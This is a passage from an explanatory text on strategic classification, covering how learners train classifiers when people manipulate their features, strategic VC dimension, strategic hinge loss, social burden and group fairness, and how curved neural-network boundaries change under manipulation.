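Once people respond, choosing a classifier means choosing an effective hypothesis, the rule on true features that the classifier produces. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, collect these rules into an effective class. In their modified training procedure, the learner counts a past applicant as accepted if she could have reached an accepted point, as the college did with its six applicants, and picks the classifier with the fewest errors. The formula above still holds if d is the VC dimension of the effective class. Sundaram and colleagues call this number the strategic VC dimension, and their definition also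 lets people differ in how much they want to be accepted.

More training examples don't make up for ignoring manipulation. In Zhang and Conitzer's example, a learner that ignores it misclassifies half the cases, no matter how many examples it has. The only error-free rule accepts a single feature vector that nobody has before manipulation, so the unmanipulated training examples give the learner no evidence for that rule.

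The strategic dimension can be smaller than the ordinary one. Suppose a charity offers a product to people based on their savings, and applicants can hide savings but can't overstate them. As with separable costs, every possible rule then acts as a threshold at the smallest balance the charity accepts, so the class of all rules has infinite ordinary dimension but strategic dimension 1.

The number of examples needed can also be larger. Suppose Ann and Ben can each obtain certain certificates, and every classifier in the class accepts one certificate and nothing else.

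| Certificate accepted | Who can obtain it | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|
| first | Ann | Ann |
| second | Ben | Ben |
| third | both | both |
| fourth | neither | nobody |

No classifier accepts two certificates, so the ordinary dimension is 1. But the class contains classifiers that accept both Ann and Ben, only Ann, only Ben, or neither, so the strategic dimension is 2. With n applicants and a certificate for each of the 2ⁿ possible groups, the ordinary dimension stays at 1 and the strategic dimension is n. Zhang and Conitzer use a construction of this kind. The other negative results on sample size also rely on giving every group its own destination.

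### Linear classifiers

The trick doesn't work on linear classifiers if everyone faces the same norm-based cost. Sundaram and colleagues prove that with p features the strategic dimension is then p + 1, the same as the ordinary one. When everyone also has the same gain, everybody within the manipulation radius of the boundary crosses it, so the effective classifier is also linear, with the boundary moved back by that radius. The result still holds when people want acceptance to different degrees, or when some want rejection. The strategic dimension drops by one for each independent direction in which people can move at no cost.

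When costs differ from person to person, the strategic dimension can be infinite, even with two features and equal gains. The proof puts n people, for any n, at the same location and places 2ⁿ points on a circle around them, one for each possible group of those people. Each person's cost lets her reach only the points for groups she belongs to. A straight line can separate any one point from the rest, and only members of that point's group can reach it, so a linear classifier can accept exactly the members of any group. The learner sees the costs of everyone in the training data, but those costs follow no pattern that would carry over to new people.

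A learner with enough data may still have no fast way to find the classifier. Even without manipulation, minimising the training error of a linear classifier is NP-hard when no linear classifier fits the data perfectly. Sundaram and colleagues therefore assume that some linear classifier classifies every record correctly after people respond, and ask when a fast algorithm can find one.

| Cost of moving | Who wants acceptance | Strategic dimension | Finding a perfect classifier |
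|---|---|---|---|
| same for everyone | the unqualified at least as much as the qualified | at most p + 1 | fast |
| same for everyone | any pattern | at most p + 1 | NP-hard |
| differs by person | the unqualified want it, the qualified don't | can be infinite | fast |
| differs by person | the unqualified at least as much as the qualified | can be infinite | NP-hard |

The standard model, in which everyone has the same gain, belongs in the first row. There the learner only has to separate the original records as usual and then move the boundary forward by the manipulation radius. The second row includes ordinary situations, such as a college whose best applicants are also the most eager to get in. The hardness results apply only to minimising the training error, and Sundaram and colleagues leave open whether another fast method would work.

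A learner can sometimes do better by choosing the classifier at random, which never helps without manipulation. Sundaram and colleagues report examples with linear classifiers, and the exam is another if only applicants above 9 are qualified. The right threshold would be 11, but the scale stops at 10. A threshold of 10 admits everyone above 8, which misjudges 10% of applicants, and no other fixed rule does better.

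Suppose the college announces that it will toss a coin, setting the threshold at 10 on heads and picking it uniformly at random between 8 and 9 on tails. An applicant with 8.5 who leaves her score alone has a one-in-four chance of admission, which is worth 0.5 to her. Presenting a 10 also gives her 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so she has no reason to move. Applicants above 9 do better by moving to 10, and all of them get in. The college now wrongly admits only a quarter of those between 8 and 9, an error of 2.5%. For this to work, applicants must know the odds but not the result of the draw. Randomising doesn't help in the adversarial problem when attackers lose nothing by making the moves open to them.

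### Discouraging people from moving

Zhang and Conitzer also study incentive-compatible classifiers, which nobody can gain by gaming. If such a classifier accepts x', it must also accept everyone who could pass for x'. The number of records needed to learn one has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the class. In place of d, the bound uses the size of the largest group in which nobody can pass for anybody else, even through a chain of moves. For the charity this number is 1, because the richer of any two people can always pass for the poorer. The learner can therefore search every incentive-compatible rule without overfitting, whereas searching every possible rule in ordinary learning would lead to overfitting.

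This restriction costs no accuracy when moves are transitive, meaning that anyone who can pass for B can also pass for everyone B can pass for. Hiding savings is transitive, but moves limited by distance are not, since an applicant who can add 2 points can't necessarily add 4. Lechner and Urner show that if features are whole numbers and everyone can move up or down by 1, the only incentive-compatible rules accept everybody or reject everybody. With equal numbers of qualified and unqualified people, either rule misjudges half of them.

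They propose a compromise, the strategic manipulation loss. Given a manipulation graph, a classifier incurs a loss of 1 on a person if either

- it misjudges her true features, or
- it rejects her true features but accepts some point she can reach.

The second condition applies to qualified people as well, because they would have to alter their features to get a verdict they deserve. The loss is never smaller than the ordinary strategic error, so a classifier with a low loss is also accurate after people respond. However, an accurate classifier can still have a high loss. In the exam example, a threshold of 7 makes no errors but has a loss of 20%, the same as every other threshold from 5 to 7. Lechner and Urner count this as an advantage, because the choice then depends on how many people each rule affects. Suppose people stand at 1, 2, 3 and 4, those at 3 and 4 are qualified, and everyone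 can move up by 1. A learner that maximizes only strategic accuracy always sets the threshold between 3 and 4. A learner that minimizes their loss does so only if more people stand at 2 than at 3, and otherwise sets it between 2 and 3.

Every class of finite VC dimension is learnable under this loss, whatever the graph. However, some classes of VC dimension 1 can be learned only if the learner is allowed to publish a classifier from outside the class.

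The loss also tolerates mistakes in the graph. Lechner and Urner define the distance between two graphs as the largest share of people, over all classifiers in the class, about whom the graphs disagree on whether a rejected person can reach acceptance. For any classifier,

true loss ≤ error on unmanipulated data + share tempted under the assumed graph + distance between the graphs

If the college assumes a radius of 2 and the true radius is 2.5, the graphs disagree about at most 5% of applicants at any threshold, so the mistake adds at most 5 percentage points to the bound. The learner can estimate the distance between the graphs without labels, but needs records of the moves open to each person. The mistake must affect few people, and a small error in the cost does not guarantee this. If a third of all applicants had a score of exactly 4.9, a tiny error in the radius could change the outcome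 for all of them.

### When each person has few moves

*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* shows that the amount of data needed for ordinary strategic accuracy depends on how many moves are open to each person. If the class has VC dimension d and nobody can reach more than k other points, the strategic dimension, which governs the amount of data needed, is at most about d·log(kd). Some classes and graphs reach d·log k, so no general bound can avoid the log k factor.

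The logarithm comes from a counting argument. Suppose a class of dimension 1 shatters m people after they respond. If each person has at most k possible moves, the group can present at most m(k + 1) points, including their original ones. A class of dimension 1 can label N points in at most N + 1 ways, and shattering m people requires 2ᵐ labelings. So 2ᵐ is at most m(k + 1) + 1, which means m can grow only about as fast as log k. With a thousand possible moves per person, the learner may need roughly ten times as much data.

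Seeing only manipulated features doesn't raise the number of training examples needed, because the learner can publish a rule that accepts everyone while it collects data. Nobody then has a reason to change their features, so the learner sees the true ones. A bank would have to lend to every applicant during this period. If mistakes during training count, the learner can't use this approach, and for deterministic learners the number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to k instead of log k.

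The paper also covers a learner who knows only that the true graph belongs to a finite collection G. This learner sees each person's true features first, then publishes a rule that accepts every point except that one, so the person moves to a reachable point at random. Graphs with far too many arrows can also be consistent with the observed moves. The learner therefore considers the graphs that contain every observed move and allow some classifier to fit all the labels, and picks the one with the fewest arrows at the observed points. Not knowing the graph raises the number of records needed by roughly k·log|G|/ε, and some dependence on log|G| is unavoidable. These figures assume that a perfect classifier exists. Without one, the learner is guaranteed only a loss within a factor of about k of the best achievable. A real institution could hardly publish a new rule for each applicant, so the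 result is more useful as evidence that the data requirement is modest than as a procedure.

### A simple class that becomes unlearnable

*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) proves that a class with VC dimension 1 can have infinite strategic dimension, even when there is a single numerical feature and everyone can move the same distance. This seems to contradict the abstract of *Learnability Gaps*, which states, "We essentially show that any learnable class is also strategically learnable".

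In brief, their construction numbers the applicants 1 to n and gives every group of them a decimal code, with a 1 in the j-th decimal place if applicant j belongs to the group and a 0 if not. The code of {1, 3} is 0.101. The classifier for a group accepts one point for each member, the member's number plus the group's code, and rejects every other number. For {1, 3} it accepts 1.101 and 3.101, and for {1, 2} it accepts 1.11 and 2.11.

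The decimals identify the group, so no two classifiers accept the same point. To shatter two points, a class needs one classifier that accepts both and another that accepts only the first. Both classifiers would then accept the first point, so this class cannot shatter two points and its ordinary dimension is 1.

Suppose the applicants are at 1⅓, 2⅓, 3⅓ and so on, and each can move by up to ⅓. Under the classifier for {1, 3}, the first applicant can reach any point from 1 to 1⅔, including 1.101, and is accepted. The third is accepted by moving to 3.101. The second is rejected because there is no accepted point between 2 and 2⅔. Each classifier admits exactly the group it encodes, and the strategic dimension is n. Filmus and colleagues then place versions for every n, at every scale, side by side along the number line, which gives a single class of dimension 1 whose strategic dimension is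 infinite for every radius.

The two papers don't conflict, because the bound in *Learnability Gaps* depends on k, the number of moves available to an applicant. The first applicant can reach an accepted point for each group that includes her, or 2ⁿ⁻¹ points in all. Its base-2 logarithm is n − 1, so the strategic dimension grows with log k, as the bound allows. In the full construction k is infinite, so the bound, which requires a finite k, doesn't apply. Strictly speaking, it never applies to continuous features, because even a short interval contains infinitely many points.

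However, an infinite k alone doesn't make a class unlearnable. Thresholds on the same line, with the same intervals, have a strategic dimension of 1. The problem comes from classifiers that accept isolated points and encode information in distant decimal places, and rounding the scores removes most of it. If the college records scores to a hundredth of a point and applicants can move by 2 points either way, each applicant has 401 scores to choose from. By the counting argument, a class of dimension 1 then has a strategic dimension of at most 12.

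Lechner and Urner's theorem also still holds. Their loss penalizes a classifier for giving applicants a reason to manipulate, and each of these classifiers gives one to every applicant it admits. Even the best of them therefore has a high loss, so a learner can match it easily.

### Classes that a formula can describe

Filmus and colleagues rule out such constructions by restricting how the classifiers and the moves are defined. One fixed formula with a finite number q of adjustable parameters must describe all the classifiers, and another fixed formula must describe which points each person can reach. The formulas may use arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials, logarithms, and the phrases "there is a number such that" and "for every number". The effective classifier accepts x if the original classifier accepts some point within reach of x, so it can also be written as a formula with the same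 q parameters.

On a line, formulas of this kind can pick out only finitely many points and intervals, which rules out an endless list of coded points. A theorem from mathematical logic then implies that the effective class can label m people in at most a constant times m^q ways, so the class is learnable. If some classifier in the class is perfect, the number of records needed for a very small error ε grows roughly as q·log(1/ε)/ε.

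The theorem covers most of what engineers use, including linear classifiers, decision trees of limited depth, and neural networks of a fixed size with the usual activation functions, along with costs based on common distances. The manipulation radius may depend on a person's features, so that richer applicants, for example, can move farther. The theorem does not cover Sundaram and colleagues' example of infinite dimension because no single formula generates its costs.

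However, a short formula alone doesn't guarantee that the dimension stays finite after people move. Filmus and colleagues show that if formulas may also use the fractional part of a number, one class with a single parameter has dimension 1 before people move and infinite dimension afterwards. Allowing the sine function would also break the guarantee, because sine repeats forever and a formula can use it to pick out infinitely many separate intervals.

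The guarantee is also a weak guide to how much data to collect. Its general form contains a constant that the proof doesn't determine. When the formulas use only polynomials, Filmus and colleagues give an explicit limit for the strategic dimension, on the order of q²·p·log s, where p is the number of features and s measures the size of the formulas. For a network with 10,000 weights (q) and 20 features (p), q²·p alone is 2 billion.

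## Training a linear classifier on predicted responses

The bounds on sample size assume that the learner can find the classifier with the fewest errors after people respond. Hardt and colleagues could find it by trying every useful threshold, because separable costs left only one number to choose. A linear classifier on 15 features has 15 weights and a threshold, which is too many combinations to try. Engineers usually train such classifiers by gradient descent. They start from arbitrary weights, calculate how the error on past cases would change if each weight changed slightly, adjust the weights to lower the error, and repeat. In 2021 Levanon and Rosenfeld showed how to do this when people change their features in response to the weights.

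### Moving the training data

They call the idea strategic empirical risk minimisation. For each classifier f that the learner considers, she predicts where every past applicant would have moved and measures the loss there:

choose f to minimise the sum of L(Δ(xᵢ; f), yᵢ, f) over all past applicants i, plus λR(f)

L is the loss on one applicant, Δ(xᵢ; f) is her best response, and yᵢ is her label, which doesn't change. R is an optional penalty with weight λ. The records are unmanipulated, so the learner needs the cost function to compute the responses.

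Gradient descent fails on this objective because best responses jump. Take an unqualified applicant with an exam score of 4 who will climb at most 2 points. If the college publishes a threshold of 5, she moves to 5. She moves exactly to any threshold between 4 and 6, so a small change within that range doesn't affect how the classifier scores her. Once the threshold passes 6, her best response drops back to 4. The college could therefore avoid wrongly accepting her by raising the threshold past 6, but the gradient at 5 is zero and doesn't reflect that improvement.

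For a linear classifier and straight-line costs, a formula gives the best response directly, so the learner no longer has one optimisation problem nested inside another, as *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) notes. With a manipulation radius of 2, a person whose score w·x + b is negative moves to

x' = x − (w·x + b)w / ‖w‖²

if her distance from the boundary, |w·x + b|/‖w‖, is at most 2, and otherwise stays at x. The formula saves computing time, but the jump is still there, in the word "if".

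### Smoothing the response

Levanon and Rosenfeld fix this by replacing the applicant's modeled response with a close approximation that changes gradually as the classifier changes. Their method has four steps.

1. Replace the verdict in the applicant's payoff, which is −1 or +1, with a smooth curve. For a score z, the curve is σ(z) = ½√((z/τ + 1)² + 1) − ½√((z/τ − 1)² + 1). It rises from −1 to +1, and the smaller the number τ (the temperature), the more sharply it rises.
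2. Find the applicant's best move under the new payoff, σ(w·x' + b) − c(x, x'). This would be easy if the payoff were concave, meaning that it curved downwards everywhere, because any peak would then be the highest. With a convex cost, only the first square root in σ curves the wrong way. The convex-concave procedure replaces that term with its tangent at the applicant's current position, moves her to the peak of the resulting function, draws a new tangent there, and continues until she hardly moves. Most cases took no more than five rounds.
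3. Pass the last of these concave problems to a solver that returns the rate at which the peak shifts as w and b change, as well as the peak itself.
4. Combine that rate with the slope of a smooth loss function at the applicant's new position, and update w and b.

Smoothing makes the predicted response less accurate. Suppose that the applicant at 4 faces a threshold of 5 and a cost of ½(x' − 4)², which keeps her radius at 2. Her true best response is 5. With τ at 1, the procedure moves her to 4.42, then 4.60, and settles near 4.68, so the learner underestimates how far she goes. A smaller τ gives a sharper curve that is closer to the real verdict, but the procedure can then stop too early, because it guarantees only a local peak. With τ at 0.2, the smoothed payoff is highest near 5.3, but the curve is almost flat around 4, and the procedure stops at 4.05. Larger weights also sharpen the curve,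 so the same problem can appear during training.

Levanon and Rosenfeld set τ to 1 in training and to 0.2 for the simulated people in their tests. The test responses were therefore sharper than those predicted in training, though they still did not exactly match the theory. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld object that the method lacks guarantees, so the case for it rests on experiments.

### What the experiments found

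The main experiment repeats Hardt and colleagues' spam test. Gaming cut the accuracy of a classifier that ignored gaming from 81% to about 54%. The separable-cost algorithm reached about 69% when the quadratic share of the cost was close to zero, but fell quickly to 50% as that share grew. Strategic empirical risk minimisation recovered to about 80% once the quadratic share reached 0.2.

The separable-cost algorithm can't represent a quadratic cost, while the new method trained on the same cost that the simulated spammers faced. Part of the difference between 69% and 80% therefore comes from better information. The new method can use that information because it accepts any convex cost, which is still an advantage.

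The results were similar on two other data sets, one of 3,000 credit card customers who did or didn't default and one of 984 card transactions that were genuine or fraudulent. With quadratic costs at half, one and two times the standard level, the method clearly beat the strategy-blind classifier and came close to the accuracy possible without gaming. On records of 422 firms, a recurrent neural network trained the same way beat its strategy-blind counterpart by roughly 15 percentage points.

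There is a simpler way to recover the lost accuracy in the spam experiment, however. Moving the boundary forward, which cancels manipulation under norm-based costs, works for any cost that depends only on the change from x to x' and is the same for everyone. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* proves this for costs that charge a fixed price αⱼ for each unit of increase in feature j. An applicant then spends everything on the feature with the highest ratio of weight to price, and the threshold must rise by

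u · max over j of (wⱼ/αⱼ)

Shifting the best ordinary linear classifier in this way gives the best linear classifier after people respond. The mixed cost in the spam experiment also depends only on the change, so an engineer could have kept the strategy-blind classifier's weights, raised its threshold, and expected about 81% against exact best responses. The spam comparison used the unshifted version, which is a weak baseline for a method that uses the cost function.

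Training on predicted responses is more useful when no single shift is enough. Levanon and Rosenfeld constructed a case in which people have two features and can move only along a curve, because the second feature always equals minus the square of the first. The strategy-blind classifier got 89% right. A learner with a wrong manipulation model, which assumed that people could move freely, did far worse, at 52%. A learner who estimated the curve from the data and restricted predicted responses to its tangents got 98%.

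In another simulation, the learner could influence the cost of manipulation, as a bank can if it issues the credit cards that it counts in loan applications. Choosing the cost and the classifier together gave 97% accuracy, compared with 72% when the learner accepted the initial cost.

### A loss that needs no inner solver

For linear classifiers, Levanon and Rosenfeld's 2022 paper does away with the smoothed applicant altogether. It starts from the hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise:

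max{0, 1 − y(w·x + b)}

The loss is zero when the score w·x + b is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and grows linearly as the score moves from that point towards the wrong side. Minimising the loss while keeping the weights small favours a wide margin, meaning a large distance between the boundary and the nearest correctly classified case. Classifiers with wide margins tend to do well on new cases.

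Levanon and Rosenfeld show that the obvious adaptation, calculating the hinge loss at each person's best response, prevents the learner from using the margin to choose between classifiers that induce anyone to move. People change their features no more than they have to, so everyone who moves lands on the boundary, where the score is 0 and the loss is 1. Any classifier that induces even one person to move therefore has a margin of zero.

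Their solution is to decide whether a verdict is correct after the move but to measure distance before it. A person who can travel 2 units does best to travel straight towards the boundary, which raises her score by 2‖w‖. She is therefore accepted in the end exactly when w·x + b + 2‖w‖ is at least 0. Putting this quantity in place of the ordinary score gives the strategic hinge loss:

max{0, 1 − y(w·x + b + 2‖w‖)}

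The best response has disappeared from the formula. Only the original features remain, so the learner can calculate gradients directly.

For the unqualified applicant at 4, let w be 1 and let b be minus the threshold. At a threshold of 5, her ordinary score is −1. Her ordinary hinge loss is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, but her strategic hinge loss is 1 + (−1 + 2) = 2.

| Published threshold | Hinge loss at her true score | Hinge loss where she ends up | Strategic hinge loss |
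|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the loss in the last column falls steadily as the threshold rises, so it is the only one that gradient descent can use to move the threshold from 5 to 7. The hinge loss at the point where an applicant ends up is also the same for good and bad outcomes. If the threshold is 7, a qualified applicant with a true score of 6 moves to 7 and is correctly accepted, but her hinge loss there is 1, while her strategic hinge loss is 0.

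On small artificial data sets with two features, the strategic hinge loss needed fewer training examples than the hinge loss at the moved points, although both did about equally well with all the data. When Levanon and Rosenfeld made the optimisation harder, learners using the moved points never reached the best accuracy, and their training scores ruled out overfitting. The data consisted of two clusters of points, so these results support the mechanism but don't show how well the loss works on real applicants. More recently, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) trained with a relaxed version of the strategic hinge loss in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*.

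Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld corrected an error in the original bound on how well the loss generalises to new people. In their version, with probability at least 1 − δ, the strategic risk is at most the average strategic hinge loss on n training examples plus

(B(4X + r) + 3√ln(1/δ)) / √n

where B is the largest weight norm allowed, X the length of the longest feature vector, and r the manipulation radius. If B is 1, X is 10 and r is 2, the learner needs about 220,000 examples to bring the added term down to 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

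Unlike the ordinary hinge loss, this loss isn't convex, so gradient descent can stop at a solution that is not the best. The non-convexity comes from qualified people, for whom the term 2‖w‖ enters with a minus sign. For example, if a qualified person's single feature is 0 and b = 0, her loss is max{0, 1 − 2|w|}. This is 0 at w = ½ and at w = −½ but 1 halfway between them, which is impossible for a convex function. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld make the objective convex by adding a penalty of λ · 2‖w‖, with λ at least as large as the share of qualified people. A learner can then find the minimum reliably, but the penalty favours small weights, so the minimum may not be the most accurate classifier. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also adapt the loss to costs other than straight-line distance.

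### Who pays for the higher threshold

All these methods protect accuracy largely by making acceptance harder, including for qualified people. Milli and colleagues introduced the usual measure of the effort or expense qualified people need to be accepted, called the social burden. It includes those who would give up rather than meet that requirement, so it doesn't depend on people responding perfectly.

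In the exam example, the burden on qualified applicants is 0 at a threshold of 5. Raising the threshold to 6 removes half of the errors and increases the burden to 0.1. Raising it to 7 removes the other half and increases the burden to 0.4, so the second gain in accuracy adds three times as much burden as the first.

Milli and colleagues prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable when the cost of changing features depends only on where people rank by their probability of being qualified. Raising the threshold is then the only way to improve on the strategy-blind optimum, and it never makes acceptance easier for anyone. They conclude that an institution should usually choose a point between the two extremes. For example, an aid agency after a disaster can't afford to help everyone who games its rule, but the people it exists to help may find it very hard to change their features.

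They also use game theory to partly defend intermediate thresholds. The college has no reason to reject applicants who present exactly the threshold score if at least half of them are qualified, which is true at every threshold from 6 to 7. Each of these thresholds is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, and all of them except 7 impose a lower burden than the Stackelberg solution.

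The case for a lower threshold is stronger if some of the effort leads to real improvement. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* assumes that people who raise their features also raise their chance of being qualified, and shows that the best threshold on a single score then lies between the strategy-blind one and the strategic one. On the exam, the strategy-blind threshold of 5 imposes no burden, and it makes no errors if every point gained is genuine.

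### When some people pay more than others

An average can hide large differences between groups. Milli and colleagues call the difference in burden between two groups the social gap. If the groups have the same features but every change costs one of them κ times as much, the gap is κ − 1 times the other group's burden. For example, suppose each exam point costs some applicants twice as much as the rest. At a threshold of 6, their burden is 0.2, against 0.1 for the rest. At a threshold of 7, it is 0.8, against 0.4. The higher threshold protects the college better but widens the gap from 0.1 to 0.4.

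A gap between groups can arise even when their costs are equal. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than White borrowers who repaid theirs, so more of them had to raise their scores further to meet a higher threshold. Milli and colleagues calculated that the gap grew with the threshold at every cost per point they tried. They used real scores but assumed the costs, and the data don't show how much anyone manipulated their score.

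Unequal manipulation costs also affect who is misclassified. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) study a learner who knows each group's costs but must publish one rule for everybody. They prove that the only mistakes a sensible rule makes are wrongly admitting people from the group with lower costs and wrongly rejecting people from the group with higher costs.

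Suppose that half of the exam's applicants can raise their scores by 2 points, and the other half, for whom each point is twice as hard to gain, can raise theirs by 1. A threshold of 7 would classify the first half perfectly, and a threshold of 6 would do the same for the second.

| Published threshold | Wrongly admitted, lower costs | Wrongly rejected, higher costs | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
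| 6 | between 4 and 5 | none | 5% |
| 6.5 | between 4.5 and 5 | between 5 and 5.5 | 5% |
| 7 | none | between 5 and 6 | 5% |

Overall error is the same throughout this range, so a college that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer one threshold to another. But the threshold determines whether all the mistakes favour the first group or all of them harm the second.

Requiring the classifier to accept qualified people from both groups at the same rate can still leave a large gap in burden between the groups, as *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) observes. At a threshold of 6, every qualified applicant in the table is accepted, but those with higher costs bear twice the burden of the others.

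Hu and colleagues found cases in which subsidising a disadvantaged group backfires. In one example, features run from 0 to 1 and the learner starts with a threshold of about 0.398, which classifies the disadvantaged group perfectly. If she can subsidise that group, her best plan is to pay 44% of its costs and raise the threshold to 0.546. Some qualified members of the group are then rejected, and those who manipulate successfully pay more than before despite the subsidy. The other group faces the higher threshold with no help, and only the learner gains. Subsidies do not always backfire, and a learner can avoid this outcome by committing not to make the standard stricter when she offers one.

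### Training for more than accuracy

The penalty R in strategic empirical risk minimisation gives the learner a way to take these costs into account during training. Levanon and Rosenfeld's 2021 paper proposes three versions:

- The utility penalty is lower when people's average payoff, the value of the verdict minus what they spend, is higher.
- The burden penalty adds up the lowest cost of acceptance for each qualified person.
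- The recourse penalty counts people whom the classifier rejects and who can't afford the changes that would get them accepted. A smooth approximation replaces the count, so that gradients exist.

They tested each of the three penalties on the credit card data by training classifiers with different values of λ. In every case, a mild penalty greatly improved the social measure with little or no loss of accuracy, while stronger penalties reduced accuracy more for smaller gains.

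This is consistent with Milli and colleagues' theorem, which applies when only a threshold on one ranking matters. With 11 features and ordinary distance costs, classifiers with different weights can be about equally accurate, and the penalty selects one that burdens people less. Hikri and Rosenfeld also found, on real data, that similarly accurate models can impose very different burdens. Even with a single score, several thresholds may be about equally accurate, as they were for the college's six past applicants. There is no such choice when scores are spread evenly, as in the main exam example, because every step down from 7 reduces accuracy.

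The three penalties can also favor changes that an institution may not want. If the exam threshold falls from 7 to 5, the share of applicants with no way to gain admission drops from 50% to 30%, and the average payoff (counting admission as 2 and rejection as 0) rises from 0.8 to 1.2. But only unqualified applicants gain recourse, and they receive half of the rise in payoff. Milli and colleagues leave unqualified people out of their measure partly because acceptance can harm them, as when a bank lends to someone who will default. Of the three penalties, only the one for burden distinguishes between qualified and unqualified applicants.

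None of these penalties determines how much accuracy an institution should give up, since the learner has to choose λ. They also add up costs over everybody without comparing groups. In the example with unequal costs, a small burden penalty would break the tie in favour of a threshold of 6, which is better for both groups than 7, but the second group would still bear twice the cost of the first. Eliminating that gap would require a threshold of 5 and an error of 15%. The learner also computes every penalty from the assumed cost function, so if she doesn't know that some people's costs are double, she will underestimate their burden by half.

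Hikri and Rosenfeld consider influencing what people spend by telling them less about the classifier. Their learner announces a set of possible classifiers and privately uses one of them, and people change their features only if this guarantees acceptance under every classifier in the set. If the college used a threshold of 5 but announced only that it would lie between 5 and a mark beyond anyone's reach, these cautious applicants would all stay where they were, so the college would make no errors and nobody would spend anything. Hikri and Rosenfeld therefore add a regulator who limits how vague the announcement may be. The scheme also depends on applicants being this cautious, because an applicant at 4 who gambled on the lowest threshold and moved to 5 would get in. Secrecy can also increase what applicants spend. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) considers people who aim at the wrong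 threshold, discover the real one and adjust again, and shows that they never spend less on the two moves together than they would by going straight to the right place.

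## Neural networks and pretrained tabular models

The methods for linear classifiers rely on two properties. Everyone who manipulates their features moves in the same direction, so a short formula gives each person's new position, and the effective boundary is the published one moved back by the manipulation radius. Neither property holds for neural networks, because their boundaries bend.

A rejected applicant's best response to a neural network is the smallest change to her features that flips its decision, which is also what research on adversarial examples looks for. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) studies the most common kind of network, whose units leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find the smallest change exactly for these networks. The paper proves that, under the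 same assumption and for ℓ1 distance, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the smallest change, where n is the number of neurons. That factor is nearly 7 for 1,000 neurons. These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be easier. But applicants and the learner both face this difficulty, so it is an idealisation to assume that either can compute an exact best response to a large network.

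### How a curved boundary changes shape

Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, analyze how a classifier's boundary changes when everyone can move up to a distance α. Suppose an insurer gives a discount to people whose weight and blood pressure, on some common scale, lie within 3 units of an ideal point. If people can shift their readings by up to 2 units, everyone who starts within 5 units can get the discount. If the insurer instead publishes a radius of 1, only those who start within 3 units can get it.

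Now suppose that only people within 1.5 units of the ideal point are really healthy. Even if the insurer accepts only that point, everyone within 2 units will present it. No published rule produces an accepted disc with a radius smaller than 2 units.

Rejected regions behave in the opposite way. A rejected disc of radius 3 shrinks to radius 1 because people near its edge step out, and a rejected disc of radius 1.5 disappears. An insurer can still reject the disc of radius 1.5 by publishing one of radius 3.5.

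A formula for curvature covers both cases. Let κ be 1/r where the boundary curves around an accepted region like a circle of radius r, and −1/r where it curves around a rejected one. After people respond, the curvature is

κ / (1 + ακ)

For the accepted disc of radius 3, with α = 2, this gives 1/5, the curvature of a circle of radius 5. The result never exceeds 1/α, however sharply the published boundary curves around an accepted region. Any stretch of boundary with κ below −1/α has no effect on who is accepted, because everyone it was meant to reject can move to a nearby accepted point. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld call this a wipeout. A wipeout can also merge two accepted regions by removing a narrow rejected strip between them.

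The boundaries of neural networks often consist of flat pieces, and manipulation can make some of the corners between them impossible to reproduce. Suppose a college applicant is qualified if her exam and essay marks both exceed 5, and she can move up to 2 points in straight-line distance. Publishing a threshold of 7 on each mark nearly works. But an applicant with 5.1 on both would have to move about 2.7 points to meet it, so the college rejects her although she is qualified. If marks are spread evenly from 0 to 10, this happens to 0.86% of applicants. The effective boundary has a rounded corner, and no published rule can make it sharp. If an applicant needed only one mark above 5, a published threshold of 7 on either mark would work perfectly, because that corner points the other way.

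### What a network can no longer express

Engineers value neural networks partly because they are universal approximators, meaning that a network with enough units can approximate any boundary as closely as desired. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld conclude that this property no longer holds under manipulation. Adding capacity can't give the insurer an effective disc of radius 1.5, a narrow accepted strip or a sharp outward corner.

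Strategic movement can limit accuracy even when the true labels follow a perfectly learnable pattern. Suppose people stand at every whole number along a line, those at odd numbers are qualified, and everyone can move up to 2 points either way. The best the learner can do is accept only 3, 9, 15 and so on, at intervals of 6. People at 1 to 5 then get in, those at 6 do not, and the pattern repeats, so the learner classifies four people in every six correctly. If people can move up to α points, accuracy on this pattern is at most 0.5 + 1/⌊2α + 1⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. This limit approaches 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing, as α grows.

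This pattern is artificial, and the size of the loss on real data is unknown. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld drew 25 random points from each of two overlapping clusters and searched for the best effective classifier of any shape. Its accuracy fell further below 100% when the clusters were closer together and when people moved farther. It still clearly beat the best linear classifier when the clusters overlapped heavily, so curved boundaries are still useful. They used only 50 points because they found no fast way to search.

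Whether having fewer possible boundaries reduces the data needed depends on the class. For example, the class of rules that each reject some set of tiny discs around grid points has infinite VC dimension, but once people can step out of the discs, every rule accepts everybody and the strategic dimension is 0. For most classes of neural networks, the strategic dimension is at least the ordinary one, because rescaling the first layer's weights enlarges the whole pattern of accepted and rejected regions until nobody is within reach of a different verdict. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld also conjectured that a learnable class always stays learnable under norm-based costs, but Filmus and colleagues published a counterexample a year later using decimal-code classifiers.

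### Moving people inside the network

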